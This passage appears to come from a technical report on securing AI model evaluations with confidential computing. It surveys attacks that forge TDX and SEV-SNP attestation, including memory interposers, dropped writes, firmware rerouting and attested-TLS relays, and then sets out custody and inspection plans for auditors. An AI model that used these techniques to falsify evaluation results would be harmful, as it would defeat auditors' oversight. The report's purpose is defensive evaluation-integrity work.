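In this attack, two addresses lead to the same memory, so the host can change protected data at the first address by writing to the second. The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. Wilke, who worked on the attack, writes in a doctoral dissertation that it forged SEV-SNP attestation reports. It failed against SGX and TDX because Intel's servers already checked for duplicate addresses at start-up.

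AMD has since added a similar search. Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report shows whether the machine completed the search, so the auditor's verifier should reject any report from a machine that did not.

In August 2026, researchers showed that this kind of attack doesn't always require opening the machine. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes their attack, "Download More RAM", in which a script rewrites the capacity record on consumer memory modules that lack write protection. The researchers used it against Windows isolation features on personal computers. They did not forge an attestation report or show that server modules have the same weakness. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that changing the record requires physical access to the server, and the developer should be able to show that its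 modules are write-protected.

Battering RAM, from 2025, defeated the start-up search with an interposer for DDR4 memory. The interposer passes all traffic through unchanged while the server starts, according to The Hacker News (2025), and begins to redirect addresses only after the search has finished. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the interposer cost under $50 and that a small controller creates the duplicate addresses by holding two of the memory's address lines at a fixed level.

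On Intel's SGX, the attackers could read and write the plaintext of any enclave, because server SGX uses one memory key for all enclaves. AMD gives each virtual machine its own key, so an attacker can move ciphertext around but can't decrypt it. That was still enough to falsify SEV-SNP attestation, because the attacker only has to put an old encrypted measurement back.

Firmware can't easily stop an attack that becomes active only after the firmware's check ends. Jo Van Bulck, one of the Battering RAM researchers, states in the abstract of a talk at TU Graz that the attack defeats even the firmware defences introduced after BadRAM. His university, KU Leuven (2025), adds that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

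Battering RAM changes little for an auditor who has already excluded machines whose keys are in doubt. It works only on DDR4 memory, which in practice limits it to third-generation Xeon and AMD's Milan, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from both.

### Writes that never reach the memory

DDR5 modules receive their addresses differently, which makes the redirection trick impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without redirection. An interposer introduces an error into a chosen write command so that the memory module discards it, then blocks the signal that would have alerted the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place, and because these servers don't check memory freshness, the processor later decrypts it as if it were current.

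On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to take over a virtual machine's page tables, which translate the addresses software uses into physical memory addresses. Only the TDX module may change these tables, and it keeps them encrypted, because a hypervisor that could edit them could give one virtual machine access to another's data.

When the host supplies a new page for the tables, the TDX module first fills it with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the page keeps its earlier contents, which the attacker has prepared to decrypt to table entries of their choice. The virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

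In one of two demonstrations, they used that access to turn on debugging in somebody else's virtual machine. An attacker without the victim's key can only overwrite the encrypted debug flag with noise, which has a 50% chance of setting it. Once the flag was set, the hypervisor could read all the victim's memory through the normal debugging interface. The researchers then restored the original ciphertext, so a report requested at the end of an evaluation would have looked normal.

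In the other demonstration, the attacker forged a measurement. They launched a virtual machine containing a back door and used the machine's page tables to reach its control structure. That structure is encrypted under the virtual machine's own key, so the attacker could write plaintext to it. They replaced the measurement with that of a legitimate program, and the TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

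#### Why Intel's stronger mode doesn't stop the forgery

By default, TDX protects memory against tampering by marking which lines belong to an enclave (logical integrity). It can also add a check value to each line (cryptographic integrity).

| What the attacker does | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on debugging in another party's virtual machine | Succeeds | Fails |
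| Changes the measurement of their own virtual machine | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Cryptographic integrity detects an attacker who writes to another party's memory, because the write uses the wrong key and the check value no longer matches. But when attackers change their own virtual machine, the processor uses the right key and computes a correct check value for the false data. The check values also can't detect a dropped write, because it leaves old data in memory with a check value that still matches.

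The stronger mode is an improvement for a company that rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider, because it protects a machine that is already running the right program. In an evaluation on the developer's own server, the developer launches the virtual machine. The developer can therefore launch one with the wrong program and give it the right program's measurement, without having to break into a running machine.

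Letting the auditor start the run doesn't change this. The auditor can only ask the host to start the approved image, and the host's software controls what starts. Attestation is supposed to reveal a substitution, but this attack defeats it. For the same reason, the stronger mode doesn't protect the questions, nor does it protect the weights if another company hosts the machine.

If a developer cites cryptographic integrity as an answer to DDRop, the auditor should not count it as evidence that the measurement is true. It is still worth turning on because it makes an honest virtual machine harder to attack.

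#### What the attacker needs

The parts for one interposer and its controller cost $159 when the researchers bought enough for ten. That excludes assembly and research, but they have published the circuit plans and firmware, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat the research. Even with an engineer's wages added, the cost would be trivial for a company that trains large models.

The researchers say the board takes minutes to install. After that, the attack runs entirely in software, but the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware. A technician could install the board during ordinary maintenance, or someone could install it before the server is delivered.

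Earlier DDR5 interposers, such as the one used for TEE.fail, needed bulky laboratory equipment and a slowed-down memory bus, and an inspector might notice either. DDRop is a compact board that runs at the memory's normal speed.

The auditor has one advantage over the case of a stolen key. A thief can extract a key months before an evaluation and use it on another computer, but DDRop has to interfere with the machine that produces the report, while that machine is running. Inspecting the memory slots just before the run therefore provides useful evidence, as long as nobody can open the case afterwards. This evidence is weaker if somebody has built the circuit into the memory module itself, a possibility De Meulemeester and colleagues also raise.

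#### The effect on AMD

DDRop can also disturb virtual machines under SEV-SNP, but the researchers claim forged attestation only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the impact on AMD more limited. It also reports that a simple software patch isn't feasible and that both companies consider the attack outside their threat models.

On this evidence, AMD's current servers are the better choice against DDRop. The advantage may not last, because AMD's memory lacks freshness too. A dropped write could in principle also leave an outdated value in a genuine test program, such as an earlier count of unsafe answers, without changing the measurement.

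### Forging an AMD report without opening the server

Schlüter and colleagues forged AMD attestation reports using software alone. Locking the server in a guarded room to prevent physical attacks would not have stopped their attack, Fabricked, which they reported to AMD in August 2025 and disclosed in April 2026.

AMD builds its server processors from several small pieces of silicon joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric, which routes each memory request to either the memory modules or a device such as a network card. The motherboard's boot firmware sets some of the routing rules each time the server starts, then signals the Secure Processor to lock them. AMD's design treats this firmware as untrusted because the server's operator can replace it.

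Schlüter and colleagues replaced it with a version that never requested the lock. The Secure Processor didn't check whether the rules were locked, so the operating system could still change them. The researchers then exploited a second fault, which was that the interconnect applied device rules to the Secure Processor's memory requests before the memory rules. They added a false device rule that sent the Secure Processor's writes to an address where no device existed, so the writes were lost.

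The writes that should have set up the reverse map table (RMP) never arrived. SEV-SNP still reported a successful start, although the RMP held whatever the attacker had put there. The attacker could then write to the page that holds the measurement and replace the measurement with a copy of the approved one. Fabricked and DDRop both depend on writes that silently fail to arrive, but Fabricked needs no added hardware.

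The researchers also turned on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. As with DDRop, each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so the expected number of attempts is

1 / 0.5 = 2

Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine couldn't detect the failed attempts. An operator could use the attack to read the auditor's questions or change the model's answers while an honest test program ran. A second report at the end of the run wouldn't necessarily expose it, since an attacker who can change the flag can presumably change it back.

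#### Which firmware answers the attack

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to the missing check of the lock. It lists the firmware versions that fix it and the minimum version a verifier should accept. This report gives these versions in decimal, although AMD writes them in hexadecimal.

| Processor | Fixed firmware | Minimum SEV-SNP version in the report | Release date |
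|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Milan) | MilanPI 1.0.0.J | 29, with mitigation bit 4 | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Genoa) | GenoaPI 1.0.0.H | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 (Turin) | TurinPI 1.0.0.8 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

The researchers tested only a Turin processor, because they had no suitable motherboard for the older generations. AMD's summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", the generation that includes Turin, but the same bulletin also lists fixes for the older Genoa and Milan. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* takes this as a sign that the older chips are exposed too. The auditor should require the fix on all three generations.

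A machine with the old firmware can forge its measurement through Fabricked, but it can't sign a report as the new version because it lacks that version's signing key. The version in the report is therefore good evidence that the machine had the fix on Genoa and Turin, but not on Milan, because Shen and Qin showed that the operator can extract the seed from which every version's keys are derived.

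AMD gave the flaw a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrative privileges, which makes an attack less likely on most servers. A developer that hosts its own evaluation already has those privileges, so the auditor shouldn't treat the moderate score as a reason to accept old firmware.

The fixes came out in November and December 2025, but AMD didn't publish the bulletin until 14 April 2026, so an auditor who accepted a report from unpatched firmware in January 2026 had no public reason to refuse it. Schlüter and colleagues point out that under such embargoes cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix, even though in this threat model the provider may be the attacker. The auditor should keep the full report from every evaluation and compare its version fields with later bulletins.

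#### Why a guarded room isn't enough

Someone who can replace the boot firmware remotely can carry out Fabricked without touching the machine, so cameras and seals on the case would show no sign of it. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by the board's manufacturer, which would block an ordinary administrator. But SEV-SNP doesn't interact with that protection, so the attestation report can't show whether it was on. Large cloud companies often design their own motherboards, so they could sign any firmware.

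Updating the firmware once isn't enough either. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse*, corrupted the RMP while SEV-SNP was starting and could then change the stored measurement, with a 100% success rate. According to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, the flaw affected every generation from Milan to Turin, and AMD published its bulletin in October 2025.

Two further attacks exploit the same interconnect as Fabricked. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) changes device addresses inside the processor to make the Secure Processor write values that the attacker controls. *Mior* (September 2026) redirects the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. Because this device can return the expected answers, the Secure Processor's start-up checks pass, but the real protections in memory are never set up. The attacker can then forge a valid report.

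Four such attacks in about a year suggest that researchers will find more. The auditor should use AMD's latest bulletins to set the minimum firmware version shortly before the evaluation, instead of copying it from an older plan. If AMD has not named a version that stops a published attack, the auditor should treat the measurement as forgeable by anyone who controls the host.

The lack of a similar series for Intel is only weak evidence that TDX is safer from software attacks. Intel uses its own signed code to check how the boot firmware has configured the machine. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test this check but couldn't, because it is proprietary and undocumented. They cite a review in which Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, considered malicious boot firmware on TDX and found no weakness. The team also complained about the lack of specifications and source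 code.

### What a check at start-up can find

Developers may offer a clean memory test as evidence that nobody has installed an interposer. The test searches for duplicate addresses, which is a good defence against BadRAM because the false capacity record is already in place when the server starts. AMD's version is especially useful to an auditor because its result appears in the signed report.

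The same search for duplicate addresses finds nothing if the interposer behaves normally until the search ends, which is how Battering RAM evades it. DDRop creates no duplicate addresses, so the search can't detect it. A test that writes data and reads it back would also miss DDRop if the attacker hadn't yet turned the interposer on.

Repeating the test during the evaluation would help only a little. A program in the virtual machine can test its own memory, but on TDX the attacker needs to drop only the writes the TDX module makes when it prepares a page table. Those writes are never visible to the program, so the attacker could drop them and still let every test pass.

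Measuring the memory's speed could reveal an interposer that forces the bus to run slowly, but it wouldn't reveal the DDRop attack. Slow memory also wouldn't prove tampering, because a server can run its memory slowly for harmless reasons.

A passed start-up check should therefore count only as evidence against duplicate addresses at that moment. To rule out an interposer, someone independent has to inspect the memory slots and modules and ensure that nobody touches them until the run ends.

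The table compares the attacks. "Host control" means control of the hypervisor and, where the attack needs it, the boot firmware. The last column assumes the attacker makes no mistakes.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of parts | Platform | What the attacker falsifies | Remedy | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical access and host control | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Measurement | Firmware that searches for duplicate addresses | False capacity record on the module until someone restores it |
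| Download More RAM (2026) | Administrator rights | None | Windows PCs with unprotected modules | No attestation report; it bypasses Windows isolation | Write-protected modules | False capacity record until someone restores it |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and host control | Under $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 | SEV-SNP attestation; contents of SGX enclaves | No firmware fix; use another machine | The interposer, until someone removes it |
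| DDRop (2026) | One short visit and host control | $159 | TDX on DDR5; more limited effect on SEV-SNP | Measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine on TDX | No simple software fix | The interposer, until someone removes it |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Host control | None | SEV-SNP, Milan to Turin | Measurement and debugging flag | Firmware update | Old firmware version in the report |
| Fabricked (2026) | Host control | None | SEV-SNP, shown on Turin | Measurement and debugging flag | Firmware update | Old firmware version in the report; altered boot firmware until someone restores it |
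| BREAKFAST (2026) | Host control | None | SEV-SNP | Values that the Secure Processor writes to memory | Check AMD's latest bulletins | Check which firmware version the report shows |
| Mior (2026) | Host control | None | SEV-SNP | Attestation report | Check AMD's latest bulletins | Check which firmware version the report shows |

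## Tying the evidence to one machine in a known place

Inspecting a server's memory slots helps only if the attestation report comes from that server. An auditor could inspect a clean machine and then receive a genuine report from a different one in the developer's office. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the report, the GPU and the network connection all belong to the inspected server, and that nobody has moved or opened it since the inspection.

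### What a report leaves out

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that a report from TDX or SEV-SNP certifies what code is running but not where the processor is. AMD puts the chip's identifier in the report, and Intel puts it in the certificate of the machine's provisioning certification key, but the identifier doesn't give a location.

Timing the reply to a nonce doesn't reveal the location either. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. In the SGX experiments by Duddu and colleagues, the hardware took between 23 and 32 milliseconds to produce a report:

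(32 − 23) × 100 km = 900 km

A developer could forward the nonce to a machine across the city without a noticeable delay. Rezabek and colleagues also consider satellite positioning and mobile-phone signals, which need extra hardware and may not be precise enough.

### A GPU report borrowed from another computer

An Nvidia GPU signs a report when the virtual machine that controls it requests one, but the report doesn't identify that virtual machine or the processor it runs on. Normally, software in the confidential virtual machine requests the report, checks it and opens an encrypted channel to that GPU. The auditor relies on the processor's report to show that this software was running.

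With an extracted Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report. They then presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX. Two applications built on it, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran with no enclave protection. A developer wouldn't need to own a second GPU, because a rented one can sign the auditor's nonce.

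Putting the GPU's report in the user data of the processor's report doesn't help here, because the forger fills in that field too.

Newer standards for attaching devices don't remove this weakness by themselves. The main one, TDISP, lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity and settings before giving it access to protected memory, and it works with encryption of the link between them. But software in the virtual machine does this check, and a forger with a stolen Intel key doesn't need to run that software. Before treating a newer platform as a solution, the auditor should ask whether the GPU's own signed report identifies the processor or virtual machine the GPU is attached to, because a borrowed report can still pass if it doesn't.

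Until then, the auditor can record the certificate of each GPU in the inspected server and reject all others, which rules out a rented GPU. Someone who administers the server could still start another virtual machine on it and get a signature from a recorded GPU, so nobody with an interest in the score should administer the server during the evaluation.

### A connection that ends at the wrong machine

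The auditor's computer usually reaches the enclave over TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate that links its public key to a name. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client can also check what software the server is running. Researchers have found two ways an attested TLS connection can reach the wrong machine.

#### Diversion to a second enclave

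*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard called TLS-a. Both send the attestation report in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client can check what the server runs but loses the usual evidence of which server it has reached.

Suppose the auditor has inspected a server in a neutral data centre, and the developer runs the same approved image on a machine in its own office. Anyone who controls the network can divert the auditor's connection to the office machine. The measurement, firmware version and nonce would still be correct, because the second machine is a genuine enclave running the right program. The developer can then attack that machine's memory at leisure and read the questions.

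*TEE Anchor* treats such a diversion as dangerous only if the attacker has physical access to the second machine, since the approved program would otherwise protect the data equally well on both. In an evaluation, the developer is likely to have such a machine. Before sending any questions, the auditor's software must therefore check that the chip identifier in the report matches the one recorded at the inspection.

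#### Relay with a stolen connection key

In a relay attack, the attacker presents the right enclave's report on a connection that ends at the attacker's computer. In a TLS handshake, the auditor's computer sends g^x and the server sends g^y, where x and y are secret numbers. Both sides can compute the shared secret g^xy and derive their encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper can't. The server signs the exchange to prove its identity.

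In a typical attested version, the enclave generates a fresh signing key for the connection and puts a hash of its public half, pk, in the report together with the nonce n:

u = H( pk, n )

Suppose an attacker has extracted the private half of that key from the enclave. The attacker forwards the auditor's nonce to the enclave and receives a genuine report. The attacker then sends the auditor its own number, g^a, and signs the exchange with the stolen key. Both pk and n match the report, but the auditor's computer now shares the secret g^xa with the attacker instead of g^xy with the enclave.

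*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake and found that none prevented a relay attack. The tests used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

| What the report contains | Why a relay still works |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | The attacker can forward it |
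| The client's attestation nonce | The attacker can forward it |
| The early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | It contains nothing that only the two ends know |
| The server's public key | The attacker has the private half |
| The attestation nonce and the early exporter | The attacker can supply both |
| The attestation nonce and the public key | The attacker can supply both |
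| The attestation nonce, the public key and the early exporter | The attacker can supply all three |

None of these values depends on the shared secret g^xy, which differs between the auditor's connection and the attacker's connection to the enclave. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, when both sides can derive a value E from that secret. The report would then contain

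u = H( n, E )

The enclave computes E from its own connection, so its value won't match the auditor's if someone has inserted a computer between them. For the final report, the auditor should add the hashes of the model, test and results to the same formula.

#### How serious the relay flaw is, and what the projects did

CVE-2026-33697 is a published vulnerability to the relay attack in Cocos AI, a system for confidential computing on AMD and Intel hardware. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker must first extract the connection key, through physical access or a flaw that leaks data from the processor. The entry lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, with no patch available when it appeared in March 2026.

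In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding and acknowledge that their report isn't tied to the TLS session, but they argue that the protocol is secure as long as the key never leaves the enclave. They plan to tie the report to the handshake's encryption keys, and later to explore sending it after the handshake. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself.

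That distinction is correct, but it doesn't help an auditor much when the developer has physical custody of the server, because the connection key is in the same memory that an interposer can observe. A better protocol limits what an attacker can do with one stolen key, but it can't protect questions that the attacker reads directly from memory.

Sardar and colleagues compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9 and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are a poor guide to the danger in an evaluation. TEE.fail lets an attacker forge any TDX report, but it has no score in their comparison because it has no CVE entry.

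Other projects responded between July and September 2026, according to the same document. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable prototype, and one proposed standard was withdrawn by its drafters. Edgeless Systems published a security advisory for its product Contrast, and the company Privasys switched to sending reports after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable in September. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), so its account of the vendors' responses is the researchers' own.

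The IETF has not settled on a replacement. According to Sardar (2026), its working group on attested TLS, SEAT, is the IETF's first with formal analysis in its charter. One proposal the group is considering keeps the report in the handshake and adds a second one afterwards. Sardar and colleagues say the second report might prevent a relay, but object that it would make the first an unnecessary complication.

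Sending the report later creates another risk, because a client might send the questions before checking it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a client-side gate that holds back all data after the first handshake message until the enclave provides valid evidence that it created its own half of the key exchange. If the evidence is invalid, the gate discards the data. An evaluation needs to withhold its questions in the same way, whichever protocol it uses.

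The auditor should test the rule by sending the verifier reports that it ought to reject. According to an advisory rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, the AMD verifier in Cocos AI could accept evidence in which the user data was empty or missing. An auditor can find this kind of mistake in minutes with three reports: a valid one with an empty user data field, one from another chip, and one from an earlier connection.

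### Lists of approved processors

A list of approved processors protects against both the borrowed report and the diverted connection, but only if someone has checked where the listed machines are. Chuang and colleagues suggest such lists, and several cryptocurrency projects are introducing them.

*TEE Anchor* describes how an organisation can certify individual chips. The organisation reads the chip identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer, puts it in a certificate and signs the certificate with its own key. A verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares its chip identifier with the one in the certificate. This took about five milliseconds in tests on TDX. The certificate names the chip instead of its attestation key because firmware updates change the key.

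The manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the identifier of the machine it came from, so checking that identifier against the list also stops a forger who uses a key from an unlisted machine.

Manufacturers offer narrower versions. AMD's VLEK identifies only the cloud company. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign an endorsement for each of its machines, but they work only with SGX and TDX. Both help a customer who trusts all of a company's machines, but an auditor who has inspected one server needs a list containing only that server's processor.

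Meta seems to use a similar system for WhatsApp. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes an outside log of "authorized host identities" and AMD chip certificates. These entries could let outsiders see when Meta adds a machine, but Meta still chooses the machines and keeps them in its own buildings.

WhatsApp also sends requests through an outside relay so that Meta can't direct a chosen user to a machine it has tampered with. This anonymity gives an evaluation little protection, because the developer has to supply the weights and so knows which job is the evaluation.

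Participants at the IETF asked how a verifier gets the legitimate identifiers. If the auditor gets the list from the developer, the developer decides which machines count as legitimate. The auditor therefore has to read the identifier at the machine or rely on someone who has.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations, keeps a shared register of chip identifiers and their physical locations. According to *TEE Anchor*, adding a machine can require in-person witnessing by members, radio tags that reveal tampering, and a majority vote. This is slower and more expensive than having a company sign its own list, but no company can add a machine by itself. An auditor who can't visit the data centre gets better evidence from such a register than from the owner's word.

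A listed chip can also be moved. The organisation should revoke the chip's certificate before selling or discarding the machine, and the verifier has to check the current revocation list. *TEE Anchor* points out that an organisation can revoke a certificate at once, whereas the manufacturer may take time to revoke a key. No certificate can prevent an unauthorised move, so the accuracy of the chip list depends on the guards and records at the site.

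### A second signature from the data centre

Rezabek and colleagues tie a confidential virtual machine to a cloud company's server by adding evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security component, usually a separate chip, that records hashes of the software a server loads and signs them with its own key. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres, so the verifier has a second root certificate besides Intel's.

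In the stronger version of the design, the customer rents a whole server, and the evidence builds up in four steps.

1. As the server starts, Intel's measured-launch feature records the firmware, hypervisor and virtual TPM in the physical TPM's registers.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key in its TDX quote, and the physical TPM signs a statement about the same key.
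4. The verifier checks both signatures and the nonce, compares the software measurements, and follows the TPM's certificate to the cloud company.

Comparing measurements can't identify a machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same hashes. The TPM's certificate identifies the server, and the key hash in the quote ties the virtual machine to that server. Without that hash, an attacker could run the virtual machine at home and forward the TPM requests to a server in the cloud, which Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack.

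The design was tested on Google Cloud servers with TDX. According to *TEE Anchor*, a signature takes about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one. *TEE Anchor* lists this delay as a drawback, but it hardly matters in an evaluation that needs two reports in several hours. The other drawback it lists is more serious. Researchers have attacked TPMs without physical access, so the second root of trust adds weaknesses of its own.

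The design doesn't yet work with AMD's processors, because SEV-SNP has no hardware registers to record software that loads after launch. It is also weaker on an ordinary rented virtual machine, where the cloud company runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, so the auditor has to trust the company to do both honestly.

On Microsoft's Azure, a confidential virtual machine runs on top of a paravisor, an extra layer of software that provides devices and a virtual TPM. Rezabek and colleagues explain that with a paravisor, the TPM's measurements and the virtual machine's measurements cover different components, so the verifier can't match them. For a time, outsiders also couldn't inspect the source code of Azure's paravisor.

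A second signature helps only if it doesn't depend on the first. Some verifiers might accept a virtual TPM's key because its hash appears in the processor's report. A forger with a stolen Intel key could then invent a TPM key, put its hash in a false report, and sign both the report and the TPM's evidence on an ordinary computer. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could defeat the TDX protection of BuilderNet, a cryptocurrency service. If BuilderNet accepted Azure evidence in which only the TDX report authenticated the TPM's key, the same operator could forge that too. The auditor should trace the TPM's certificate to the cloud company's root certificate without using anything from the processor's report.

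Even two independent signatures may not protect against a stolen key. A developer could extract an Intel key from its own server, rent a genuine server in the approved cloud, and put the hash of the rented machine's TPM key in a forged quote. The proof by Rezabek and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. To close this gap, the cloud company should also confirm that the processor named in the quote is in the same server as the TPM.

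### Who keeps the machine

Every technical method above still relies on trusting whoever has physical custody of the server. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company is a reasonable choice of custodian because attacking its own customers would harm its reputation more than it could gain. This argument is plausible only for a neutral cloud company, and it doesn't extend to individual technicians, who might accept a bribe.

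A machine that the auditor buys and keeps is the best protection against a developer who wants a better score. But the auditor could fit an interposer to it and steal the model's weights, so a developer with a valuable model has good reason to refuse. A written promise from the auditor not to steal them is no better evidence than the developer's promise about the score.

Both sides can instead place the server at a third company's site and seal it so that neither can open it alone. Rezabek and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for a company's own premises. An outside authority certifies the hardware and relies on tamper-evident cases and intrusion records.

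| Arrangement | What it adds | Whom the auditor has to trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved processors | Excludes other machines and their stolen keys | Whoever checked the location and keeps the machines | An attack by the keeper |
| Proof of Cloud | Evidence that the server belongs to a named cloud company | The cloud company and its TPM certificates | An attack by the company's staff; forged quotes unless it also lists the processor |
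| Neutral cloud | Keeps the developer away from the server | The cloud company | Hidden business ties or a bribed technician |
| Auditor's own machine | Keeps the developer and the cloud company away | The auditor's own staff | Theft of the weights by the auditor |
| Jointly sealed server | Neither side can open the case unnoticed | The site's guards and the people who inspect the seals | Tampering before delivery |

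These arrangements work best together. Even if a server is sealed, the developer can divert the connection to another machine unless a list identifies the sealed server's processor, and can still attack a listed processor that isn't held in custody.

A neutral cloud that confirms the processor's identity may be worth using when the stakes are moderate. A jointly sealed server is worth the trouble if a false result could lead to the release of a dangerous model, or if the weights are valuable enough to steal.

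### A custody plan from purchase to disposal

Suppose the model fits on one GPU, and the two sides choose a new AMD EPYC 9005 server with current firmware at a site neither side owns. Staff from both sides are present whenever anyone opens the case. The plan has to cover each point where someone could fit an interposer.

| Point | How someone could fit an interposer | Check that would find it | What the check could miss |
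|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Build the circuit into a memory module | A laboratory examines modules chosen at random | A circuit only in the modules that nobody examined |
| Delivery | Open the crate and place a board under a module | Both sides lift out every module and look at the slots | A circuit inside a module |
| Set-up | Fit a board while installing the memory | Both sides watch, photograph the slots and seal the case | A trick by the technician that neither side notices |
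| Storage | Open the case when nobody is there | Seals, a switch that records opening, and a camera | A copied seal together with a disabled switch and camera |
| Just before the run | Fit a board in a few minutes, as with DDRop | Both sides compare the slots and modules with the photographs, then reseal the case | A circuit inside a module |
| During the run | Switch the server off, fit a board and restart | Any unplanned restart ends the run and leads to an inspection | A board that was already there |
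| Repair | Replace a faulty module with an altered one | Both sides install a spare from the sealed original stock | A circuit inside the spare |
| After the run | Remove a board before anyone looks | Both sides inspect the seals and slots before anybody else opens the case | Removal by someone who can copy the seals |
| Disposal | Attach an interposer as the new owner | The final inspection can't find a later attack, so the list must exclude the chip first | Use by a verifier with an old list |

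#### Purchase and delivery

The auditor should buy an ordinary machine from a dealer's normal stock without revealing what it is for. This makes it harder for anyone to prepare a special one. The developer can choose the dealer from several that the auditor proposes, so that neither side controls the purchase alone.

Circuits built into memory modules are the hardest to find by eye. Suppose the server needs 12 modules and the two sides buy 48. They draw 12 at random to install and send some of the rest to a laboratory, which can X-ray them or take them apart. If the laboratory examines all 36 and recognises every altered module, one altered module escapes only if the draw puts it in the server:

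12 / 48 = 25%

If someone altered two modules, both would have to end up in the server:

12 / 48 × 11 / 47 ≈ 5.9%

An attacker would probably alter only one module, so the sampling leaves a one-in-four chance of missing it. A larger stock reduces that chance but costs more. Keeping a few modules as spares instead of sending them to the laboratory saves money but means fewer are examined, and the two sides should record this tradeoff in the plan.

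#### Set-up and enrolment

The technicians install the modules, load the manufacturer's current firmware and photograph both sides of every module. The auditor then has to establish which chip identifier belongs to the physical machine. With the network and remote-management cables unplugged, the auditor starts the server from a disk that both parties have checked, types in a nonce and saves the attestation report. The disconnected server can't forward the nonce to another machine unless it has a hidden radio.

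The auditor records the GPU's certificate and the processor's identifier from that report. Both sides sign the list, which now contains one processor and one GPU. On an Intel machine, they should reset the platform's keys and register the machine again before recording the identifier, because a reset can change it.

Each side then seals the case in its own way. Numbered stickers are easy to buy and copy, but a layer of glitter varnish is harder to reproduce because its pattern is random. Both sides can compare the pattern with a photograph.

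#### The run

The inspection just before the run is the most important one. Both sides then reseal the case and start the server. The auditor checks that the processor identified in the report is the listed one, then sends the questions. The remote-management port stays unplugged so that nobody can replace the firmware over the network.

In an ordinary server, nobody can remove a memory module and insert an interposer board without interrupting the computer's work. An enclave that keeps its private key only in memory would lose the key in that interruption. Continuous operation is therefore useful evidence that nobody has fitted an interposer since the run started. If the power fails, the run ends even if the seals look intact, and the two sides inspect the machine before starting another. The public log should list the interrupted run with the other abandoned runs.

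If a memory module fails, the two sides also need to open the case together, install a spare and keep the faulty module, because a conveniently timed failure may be part of an attack.

#### Inspection and disposal

The two sides inspect the server again after the run. If they find a board that wasn't there before, they have to discard the score and assume that the questions and weights have leaked. Clean inspections before and after the run, with unbroken seals and no restart in between, are much better evidence than either inspection alone.

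The seals can come off once both sides have signed the inspection record, but the processor's key remains a risk. A later owner could extract it and sign a false report with the nonce from the old evaluation. The two sides should remove the chip from the list before it leaves the site and put the real report in a public log while they still control the machine, so that readers can reject any report that appears later. If the stakes are high, they can destroy the processor, or keep it in sealed storage for as long as anyone may need to dispute the result.

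## Deciding how much weight a signed result gets

An auditor or regulator will usually receive a signed score from a machine that someone else chose and kept, and will have to decide how much to trust it. Few evaluations will come with a jointly sealed server and inspection records from purchase to disposal. The signature looks the same with or without these safeguards, so the decision depends on how hard it would have been to get a valid signature on a false result.

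### The order of the checks

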